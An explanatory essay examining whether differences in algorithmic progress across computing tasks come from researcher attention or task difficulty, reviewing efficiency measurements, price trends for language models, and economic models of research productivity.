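# Does algorithmic progress follow researcher attention or task difficulty?

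## What the question asks and how its terms are measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods computers use, rather than in the computers themselves. It lets a machine reach the same result with less computation or data, or a better result with the same resources. Methods for some tasks improve every few months, while methods for others hardly improve for years. Two possible explanations are researcher attention, meaning how much effort people put into a task, and task difficulty, meaning how much effort a given improvement takes.

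The question comes from a caveat in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown estimated how far the computing power needed to train an image classifier had fallen since 2012, and added a few figures for translation and games. Every task they chose had received large amounts of researcher time or computing power, and the field already agreed that progress on each had been large. They expected similar rates on other tasks that met both conditions, but were unsure about tasks that did not, such as certain kinds of reasoning. They warned that high-investment problems might be "quite biased towards ones we're making progress on". So investment may have produced the progress they measured, or researchers may have invested where progress was already under way. They also cited a similar warning from Katja Grace, who advised readers of her 2013 survey of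 six areas of algorithmic progress to treat its rates as optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems are easier to notice.

The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a neglected field, because more money and people will speed up the field much more if attention sets the pace than if difficulty does. Several areas of AI safety research are candidates for such funding. Alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, including when it has reason to hide that it does not. Robustness research tries to make systems and their safeguards withstand deliberate attack. Anomaly detection flags inputs, events or behaviour that differ from the norm.

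### Progress as efficiency

An efficiency gain is the factor by which the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance have fallen. Hernandez and Brown set that level at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet, which set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, achieved this score in 2012. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could reach it with 44 times less computation.

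The doubling time is the time in which efficiency doubles at the measured rate. For a gain G over a period T:

doubling time = T / log₂ G

A 44-fold gain is about 5.46 doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every 15.4 months; Hernandez and Brown report 16. The figure depends on its starting point. AlexNet's training took 90 passes through the photographs, but 62 gave almost the same accuracy. If training had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 17 months.

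Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the Transformer that largely replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a lenient target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. A field that can afford larger runs may therefore record faster algorithmic progress than a poorer one, even if its researchers have had no more ideas.

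Efficiency can also improve while the best attainable result stays the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a test on which reaching 50% takes fewer resources every year, but nobody scores above 75%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore estimates progress both as the reduction in computation needed for a fixed capability and as the gain in capability from a fixed amount of computation.

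Capability usually means a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare methods. The state of the art is the best result reported on a benchmark up to a given date. Equal gains in score do not represent equal progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, since the first change removes all but about one in 500 errors and the second removes slightly less than half. A benchmark is saturated when scores near the ceiling are so close together that it no longer separates methods. Researchers then can't tell from flat scores whether the methods have stopped improving.

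The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, counts better training data as algorithmic progress and suggests that data may account for most of it. People who improve training data often publish no papers on algorithms, which is one of several reasons researcher attention is hard to measure.

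### Counting attention

Nobody has a direct record of how much thought has gone into a task. Researchers use stand-ins instead, and each can mislead.

One measure of researcher attention is the number of authors, but it depends on whom one counts. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho counted the people who had published on a subject according to the topic labels in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found that their results depended on which labels they chose. For computer chess, one could count the programmers of the leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count will grow much faster because it starts from a few people. Authorship norms also change over time. According to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), the average paper has more authors than it used to, while output per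 author has declined once shared credit is taken into account. The number of authors may therefore rise much faster than the amount of work.

A newer problem with paper counts is that the number of papers on a task can rise with nobody new working on it, if language models help scientists write even slightly more papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who began using language models to draft manuscripts then produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. Three economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, objected that the method could show such a rise even if language models had no effect. It dated adoption from an author's first paper that showed signs of AI use, so the month before adoption could not include such a paper and was likely to have fewer papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied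 in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* with comparisons that avoid this problem. In one, authors who adopted in 2023 produced 17% to 25% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strictly the detector was set. The reply makes no causal claim, and the size of the effect is still in dispute.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count papers as an input to research or an output. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat papers and patents as outputs, and headcount and computing equipment as inputs. Others use paper counts to measure effort. If they then find that paper counts rise with progress, they may have compared two measures of progress.

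Benchmark submissions are actual attempts, but public leaderboards show only those that people chose to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and where some companies could test many variants of a model in private and release only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. The public record would then show one submission instead of 20, and part of any gain in score would come from selecting the best variant.

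Money is the broadest stand-in for researcher attention. But Erdil and colleagues note that spending can push up the price of research, so twice the budget buys less than twice the work if wages rise or the extra researchers are less productive than those already there. Computing power avoids the wage problem, but outsiders can't observe most of its use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went into the final training runs of models it released. Even those runs are becoming harder to observe. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

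### Measuring difficulty without going in a circle

Testing whether difficulty affects progress requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the pace of progress. If a task counts as hard because it has barely improved in ten years, then "hard tasks improve slowly" is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of benchmarks for language understanding, describes how neglect could be mistaken for difficulty. An unpopular benchmark gets few submissions, so its state of the art hardly changes, and people may come to see it as difficult.

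One possible measure of a task's difficulty is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a measure of this kind when it describes what AI systems can do by the length of the tasks they complete. Researchers can measure human time before anyone has tried to automate a task, but it tracks difficulty for machines poorly. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but programs did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

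That contrast is often taken for a law, known as Moravec's paradox, that what is hard for people is easy for machines and the reverse. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the pattern comes largely from what researchers find interesting. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid tasks that look hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. If this is right, the tasks that look hopeless seldom acquire a benchmark or a literature, so a comparison of tasks that do have a research history leaves out many of the hardest ones and will tend to understate the importance of difficulty.

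Difficulty can sometimes be measured more firmly with a mathematical proof. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them two at a time needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of n log n comparisons. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million comparisons, while methods that need on the order of n² comparisons make roughly a trillion. Quicksort, published in 1962, already averages on the order of n log n comparisons, so later researchers could reduce the number only by a constant factor, however many of them worked on it. Machine learning has no measure of difficulty this clear, as OpenAI remarked in its summary of the 2020 measurements.

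A weaker kind of evidence comes from NP-completeness, a label for thousands of problems that most computer scientists believe no method can solve efficiently in every case. This belief rests on an unproved conjecture and concerns worst cases. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is NP-complete, yet programs for it have become much more efficient on the formulas people want solved.

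Two further measures concern what a method has to learn from: how easily answers can be checked, and how much data and knowledge exist. A chess program can play millions of games and score each one immediately, but no automatic procedure can grade a million legal arguments. As for knowledge, AI as Normal Technology suggests that medical reasoning by machines may be limited by how much medicine anyone knows. Both measures can be assessed without looking at a progress curve, but attention can affect them, because a determined group can assemble a dataset or build an automatic checker. It is therefore safest to record them as they stood before the period of progress being explained.

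### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that attention drives progress. If so, progress on equally difficult tasks will differ when they get different amounts of effort, and progress on a neglected task will speed up once researchers turn to it. Sponsors have often acted on this belief. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts how the US standards agency NIST put more than $6.5 million into a face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. Such cases help test the hypothesis because the push came from outside the field, although a sponsor may favour problems it thinks are ready to be solved.

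If task difficulty determines the rate of progress instead, tasks that receive the same effort should progress at different rates, and the independent measures of difficulty should predict which ones lag. Adding researchers to a hard task would do little to speed up progress on it.

Researcher attention and task difficulty probably both affect algorithmic progress. The question is how much of the variation in progress between tasks comes from each. Progress depends on how much effort goes in and how much each unit of effort yields. Economists measure this yield by the returns to research effort, r, which in steady growth is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If research input grows by 10% a year on two tasks, and efficiency grows by 20% on one and 5% on the other, r is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Attention cannot explain that difference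 if the inputs were counted correctly.

The remaining hypotheses describe ways a link between attention and progress could be misleading. One is reverse causation, in which researchers move to tasks because those tasks are already improving. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a study of the machine-learning literature, found that methods usually become popular after a milestone, such as beating earlier methods on a benchmark by a wide margin. The 2020 efficiency record begins with such a milestone, AlexNet, whose success drew people to neural networks. Private investment in AI startups then rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Hernandez and Brown think such investment probably helped efficiency keep improving, so attention and progress may have influenced each other within this one trend.

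Checking whether attention rose after progress can help detect reverse causation, but it can't rule it out, because researchers may also move to a problem early when it looks ready to be solved. Economists usually address this with an instrument, something that changes the amount of effort and affects progress only through that change. Erdil and colleagues looked for one when they studied the chess engine Stockfish, but found none that was convincing and had enough data. They concluded that their estimate of how strongly effort affects progress might be too high or too low.

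Spillover is improvement on one task that comes from research aimed at another. Hernandez and Brown credit much of the 44-fold gain to techniques that are not specific to photographs, such as residual connections, which let signals skip over layers of a network. If spillover dominates, neglected tasks should improve whenever a suitable general technique arrives, and the number of researchers working on a task should predict little of its progress. Spillover also makes it hard to define which research counts as effort on a task. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but gave up because the savings had come from work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to build a data series that captured all of that work.

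## How fast efficiency has improved in different fields

Measured doubling times for efficiency range from less than a month to more than ten years, and some methods have not improved in decades. Part of this spread comes from differences in the tasks, periods and metrics researchers chose, so attention or difficulty needs to explain only the rest.

### Fields picked for their progress

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records on satisfiability, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that better methods had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

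Most of her figures can't be ranked against each other because they are in different units. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Even within one field, the choice of unit can determine whether progress seems to be slowing. For example, each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds only a roughly fixed number of Elo points.

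Two of her fields can be compared because she reports how much faster the programs became. In the satisfiability competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, a rate that doubles it every 5 to 14 years. Some programs for mixed-integer programming, the search for the best plan when certain quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year. Worst-case difficulty does not explain the gap, since mixed-integer programming is at least as hard as satisfiability by that measure.

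Some of the differences between fields may come from how each record was compiled. The competitions ran rival programs on fixed hardware and published every result. Mixed-integer programming attracted notice because it had already improved so much. Progress in satisfiability also looks much faster in retrospective surveys, whose compilers chose the problems afterwards, than in the competitions.

This is one of Grace's reasons for calling her estimates optimistic. Another is that authors have motives for choosing their examples. People arguing for investment in large-scale simulation, as one of her sources does, have reason to feature the algorithms that improved fastest. She also suspects that things that are easy to measure improve faster than things that aren't, particularly when researchers use the measure to guide their work. For example, scoring speech recognition in one setting is easier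 than measuring the range of settings in which it works, so the score may rise faster than the usefulness. She therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective analyses, and gives more weight to problems that someone singled out before they had improved.

The longest of the fast records fails that test. Robert Bixby compared successive releases of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on 1,892 mixed-integer problems from universities and industry, with the hardware held fixed. Hernandez and Brown replotted his results by release date and found that performance doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That is a gain of several hundred thousand-fold, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. Bixby designed the benchmark and did the analysis while he was chief executive of Gurobi, so he had an incentive to show large gains. However, the benchmark stopped each search after 30,000 seconds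 and recorded that time even if the solver had not finished, which understated the gain by making older releases look faster than they were. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with more measured progress over those years, so the record belongs at the top of the range.

Their own measurements cover four tasks in AI. The table sets them beside the two optimisation records.

| Task | Span of the record | Efficiency gain | Doubling time | Source |
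|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 2007–2011 | 5–15% a year | 5–14 years | Grace |
| Mixed-integer programming | 21 years | several hundred thousand-fold | 13 months | Bixby, in Hernandez and Brown |
| Image classification, AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 16 months | Hernandez and Brown |
| Image classification, ResNet's higher accuracy | 4 years | 10-fold | 17 months | Hernandez and Brown |
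| Translation, level of an early neural system | 3 years | 61-fold | 6 months | Hernandez and Brown |
| Translation, level of a later Google system | 1 year | 9-fold | 4 months | Hernandez and Brown |
| Go | 1 year | 8-fold | 4 months | Hernandez and Brown |
| Dota 2, a team video game | 2 months | 5-fold | 25 days | Hernandez and Brown |

The Go and Dota figures come from single research groups improving their own systems over short periods, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing them with the work of a whole field. The gap between translation and image classification is harder to dismiss. For images, two accuracy levels give almost the same doubling time, so the choice of level probably does not explain the gap. The choice of period might, because both translation records end with the Transformer, and a short record that ends at a breakthrough will show a faster rate than one that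 also includes the years of slower progress around it.

All of these AI records also start when a system first reached the chosen level of performance. Hernandez and Brown suspect that larger gains came earlier. Mastering Go by enlarging an older program built for Atari games might have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional. A record that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that saving. Such records can therefore understate progress most on tasks where the main achievement was to make something possible at all.

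### Algorithms in textbooks

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) selected problems by importance, whether or not anyone had made progress on them. They went through 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, listed the problems that the textbook writers thought important enough to discuss, and used more than 1,137 research papers to trace the problems' histories. This gave 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the methods for one problem.

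They counted a new method as an improvement only if it reduced the number of steps in the worst case as the input grows. The yearly rate for an input of size n is

yearly improvement = (steps of the first method ÷ steps of the latest method)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. One of the fastest families finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed on the order of n³ steps. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to the order of n, a trillion-fold saving for a list of a million numbers.

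Most families are very different. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even on very large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because the first method took exponential time and a later one did not. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the initial method. Progress came in rare jumps, whereas Grace found smooth curves when she looked at speed or accuracy in practice.

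Problem size accounts for some of the differences. Replacing a method that needs n² steps with one that needs n makes it a thousand times faster on a thousand items and a billion times faster on a billion. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand and 28% a year for inputs of a billion. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% at the smaller size and 43% at the larger. But some families barely improved at any size, so problem size cannot explain their slow progress.

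In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) searched the literature for proofs of the minimum number of steps any method would need to solve each of the 113 problem families. She found that 64% of the families had reached their bound, apart from constant factors, and another 15% were close to it. This is the strongest evidence in any of these records that difficulty can stop progress. It also fits the slowdown in improvements, from about a third of the existing families during the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s.

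The 64%, however, includes problems such as finding the travelling salesman's shortest tour, where the bound says that every exact method takes exponential time if a widely believed conjecture is true. Among the 82 families with polynomial methods, which remain practical on much larger inputs, 50 had reached their bound. More importantly, a family at its bound did not necessarily improve slowly. The list problem above reached its limit by improving a trillion-fold in five years, while other families are at theirs because their first method was already the best possible. Liu does not count these two groups separately, so her figures explain why progress stops better than they explain why nearly half the families barely improved.

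Sherry and Thompson suggest that the algorithm families that showed no improvement may have received little attention from researchers, already had optimal methods, or remained intractable at the sizes considered. They could not say how many families fit each explanation. Some of the lack of improvement also comes from how they counted. When one exponential method replaced another, they recorded no effective improvement because large inputs stayed out of reach. By that rule, the satisfiability programs would have made no progress, even though they got faster on the formulas used in competitions.

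The slowdown since the 1970s also has more than one possible explanation. Approximate methods, which Sherry and Thompson left out, became more important over the same decades. Interest in approximation may have drawn researchers away from exact methods and slowed progress on them. Or the slowdown may have come first and led researchers to turn to approximation.

This is the widest sample not chosen for its success, but it does not represent neglected problems, because each family had to appear in a textbook and have at least one research paper devoted to it. Liu expects textbook problems to be unusually well studied. If so, recognizing a problem as important was often not enough to produce progress, though this does not show what a large increase in effort would have done.

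### Language models and the size of the training run

Anson Ho and colleagues took a statistical approach to a field where everyone agrees that progress has been fast. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), they gathered published results from models of different dates and sizes and fitted an equation to them:

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. q_N and q_D represent how well the methods of the time use parameters and data. Ho and colleagues assumed that both grow exponentially over time, so the trend they found is steady partly because of that assumption. They estimated that the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over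 roughly the decade to 2023. They caution that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of evaluating their models over time, which would look like progress.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers know things about the quality of their methods that the data do not show, and may decide how much computation to use partly on that basis. Model size then depends partly on this hidden quality, so the equation cannot properly separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite the note as a reason to think the true gain may be about ten times smaller.

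Gundlach and colleagues also tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements less than doubled the computation needed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the move from the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the components together gave only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

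Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they let the size of the training run grow. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. They extrapolated it to about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the amount that the growth trend among notable models implies for 2023, and got a factor of 352. The second innovation was a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, favoured larger models too strongly. Its 2022 replacement, Chinchilla scaling, increases both equally, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the same number of operations. The remaining innovations contributed a factor of about 2.6 at every scale.

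These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms to work out how much each contributed. By this measure, the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. The 22,000-fold estimate is still about 6.5 times as large as their reconstruction, and better training data, which they did not test, may explain part of the gap.

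Small models gained much less over the same decade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold for training runs of around 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which are tiny by current standards. Moore's law alone would have given a gain of about 32-fold over ten years. The same innovations in the same field therefore improved efficiency either modestly or several thousand-fold, depending on how much computation the user had.

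The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of this series relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because its advantage over them grows with each larger run. Relative to ordinary Transformers, its efficiency stays constant, at twice theirs for every size. The series uses the same design throughout, so the 63% growth rate comes from larger training runs and the comparison with an outdated method.

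These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is around a million times larger than the smallest runs used to fit the trend. More careful tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling between the designs by a quarter, the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain, but the factor of 352 is much less certain than the experimental results behind it. The objection to comparing fields by a single rate does not depend on the factor's exact size.

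### The price of a fixed score

Language model prices offer another way to compare tasks within a single field. Epoch AI tracked how quickly the price of matching leading models' scores fell on six benchmarks. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Much of the hundredfold difference between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data comes from the level of performance and the period measured, so it does not show that some tasks improve much faster than others. The steepest price decline is for the same science questions as the 40-fold figure, but at the higher level set by GPT-4o. It rests on four models released over seven months of 2024, during which the lowest price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens (the fragments of words by which companies charge). The fall becomes roughly 900-fold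 only when the fitted trend is extended to a full year. One of the slowest declines, for GPT-3.5's level on a programming test, covers 18 months. Epoch AI notes that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

Longer records give a narrower range. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark. The total cost matters because newer "reasoning" models write far more tokens before they answer, so a low price per token can still mean a high price per answer. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on software repairs. The software figure comes from only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes no progress.

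Even the gap between science and mathematics may have little to do with methods. Competition can force companies to cut prices even when they haven't become more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues also looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaving providers less room for a markup. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better methods contributed about threefold a year. The margins of error are wide here too, but there is no sign that methods for mathematics gained efficiency faster than methods for science.

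The level of performance made a much larger difference. On the science questions, the price of scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. This is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty simply slowed efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the stronger models made more use of techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. There has also been less time for cheaper models to match a level that only the newest models can reach, which leaves more room for its price to fall.

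Later figures fall within the same broad range. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the overall price of AI had fallen 13-fold year over year. Hardware accounts for little of this fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The remaining fall, nearly ninefold, reflects better methods, competition and any other changes in pricing.

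Token prices fall far more slowly when quality isn't held constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked them within each class of product. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but showed no clear trend for flagship models, where the premium for reasoning keeps prices high. Models in each class also improved over this time, so these rates don't measure how fast the price of a fixed level of performance fell. A comparison of tasks would be misleading if it held performance constant for one and let it rise for another.

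### Progress without a count of effort

Better measurement shrinks some of the differences in improvement rates, particularly among language benchmarks, but leaves others. Algorithms for many textbook problems hardly improved, while those for others improved enormously. None of the records include how much work went into each problem.

Grace mostly collected results rather than data on effort, because effort is hard to measure from outside. Even if a chess program belongs to one person, an outsider doesn't know how many hours that person spends on it, or how many of the ideas came from other programmers. She thought it safe to assume that effort stays roughly constant over a few years, which would mean that a sudden jump within one field has another cause. This assumption doesn't help when comparing fields, because effort may differ many times over between them.

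The language-model studies do include one input, the computation used to train each model. This measures the resources used to apply a method, but it is a poor measure of the effort that went into discovering it. For example, a large company can train a huge Transformer without having helped invent the architecture.

Either researcher attention or task difficulty could explain the contrast between satisfiability and mixed-integer programming. Hernandez and Brown point out that linear programming, the family to which they assign Bixby's problems, had long attracted commercial interest, unlike some of the other optimisation problems in Grace's survey. Paying customers may have drawn in more programmers, who then made the solvers faster. It may instead be that industrial planning problems contained more structure for programmers to exploit. Separating these explanations would require counting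 the people who worked on each problem over the same years and comparing the gain per unit of effort.

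## Does counted research effort predict progress?

When researchers have counted both effort and progress, they have sometimes found that more effort goes with faster progress within a field. They have not determined how much of the difference in progress between fields comes from effort, partly because effort and progress usually rise together.

### The Jones law of motion

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to single technologies:

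(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is efficiency and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, so the left side is the growth rate of efficiency. I is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how strongly growth responds to input at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.4, they produce only 32% more, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0, growth does not depend on research input. The exponent β describes how much harder improvement becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve. The constant θ covers everything else that makes one task easier to improve than another.

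Attention therefore enters through I and λ, and difficulty through θ and β. However, λ may also depend on difficulty, since some tasks may be hard to split among many people, which would lower λ.

Comparing fields at a single moment cannot separate the effect of attention from that of difficulty. Suppose two fields have reached the same efficiency, λ is 0.4 in both, and one has 100 times as many researchers. If the tasks are equally difficult, the larger field will improve 100^0.4, or about 6.3, times as fast. But if its θ is 6.3 times lower because its task is harder, both fields will improve at the same rate. The larger field would still be far slower without its extra researchers, which an observer comparing only the two rates could miss.

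Comparing a field with its own past helps because θ drops out. If the number of researchers doubles and nothing else changes, growth should rise by 32%. In practice, efficiency will also have risen, which slows growth through β. To estimate λ and β separately, we need periods in which effort and efficiency did not simply rise together.

The equation becomes simpler in steady growth, when efficiency and input both grow at constant rates. The left side is then constant, so A^(−β) I^λ must be constant too. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

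λ g_I − β g_A = 0, and therefore r = g_A / g_I = λ / β

where g_A and g_I are the growth rates of efficiency and input, and r is the returns to research effort. If r is 0.5, for example, input must quadruple for efficiency to double.

This result doesn't depend on θ or the number of researchers. In steady growth, a field with 100 times as many researchers as an equally difficult one will be further ahead, but it won't improve faster unless its input also grows faster. It is therefore better to compare doubling times with the growth in researchers than with their number.

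### Chess programs and the US economy

Some of the best evidence that effort matters comes from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of its playing strength, starting in 2013, and converted them into efficiency based on how much strength extra computing time adds, so that a gain of about 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program.

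The best fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. On these estimates, doubling the number of tests would raise the growth rate by about 31%. Each time efficiency doubled, the project would need about 2.3 times as many tests to keep the same growth rate. If testing had no influence, a result this strong would occur about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004).

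Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the record and checked it against the rest. The later results were about 16 times as likely under the version that included testing as under a version with λ fixed at zero. They regard this as a slight advantage, and think a change in the model or extra controls could still overturn the finding.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This calculation assumes steady growth, which Stockfish had apparently not reached. With an r of 0.83, a 23% annual increase in testing would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year.

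Without an instrument, the estimate may still reflect reverse causation. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Those ideas would then explain both the extra tests and the faster progress, and paying for more tests without new ideas would achieve less than the estimate implies.

In the US economy, the link between effort and progress is much harder to establish. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort is rising across industries, products and firms while progress per researcher is falling sharply. Their example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find, which means that β is above zero in the Jones law.

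This conclusion assumes that the extra researchers helped. If chips improve at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows 18-fold, the task may have become harder and the new researchers may have made up for it. But the same record would result if λ and β were both zero, in which case chips would improve at the same rate however many people worked on them.

Erdil and colleagues looked for evidence against that second possibility in Bloom's data on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Their fitted value was about 0.25, but they could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no influence (p = 0.13).

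Productivity and research input rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Almost anything else that grew steadily over those decades might fit nearly as well as the number of researchers.

The measure of research input could also be wrong. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A better count might show a stronger connection to productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude only that anyone who believes researchers drove US productivity needs reasons from outside this dataset, not that researchers contributed nothing.

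### Four fields of computing

Erdil and colleagues then studied four fields of computing. They took the efficiency figures from earlier studies and counted the authors who had published on each subject. The table gives their results and adds the doubling time of the number of authors, which is the product of the two columns before it.

| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Efficiency growth ÷ author growth | Doubling time of authors | 90% interval for r |
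|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 13 months | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 18 months | 0.46–3.67 |
| Satisfiability (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 8.3 years | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 9.5 years | 0.25–3.10 |

Efficiency and the number of authors both grew about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming. In these two fields and in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, efficiency grew roughly one and a half times as fast as the number of authors. At face value, growth in attention accounts for nearly all the difference in how fast efficiency grew across the three fields. Satisfiability is the exception, because its number of authors grew only slightly faster than linear programming's, but its efficiency grew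 about three times as fast.

This comparison is calculated from the tables rather than reported by Erdil and colleagues, and the numbers behind it are uncertain. The vision figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which modelled the accuracy of more than a hundred published image classifiers as a function of computation, data and year. Its 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4 to 25 months, so with the same count of authors, the ratio for vision could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.3. The 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown measured for a shorter period would make it about 0.8. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that Hernandez and Brown's method might give rates that differ by a factor of about ten, depending on whether the target accuracy is easy or hard to reach.

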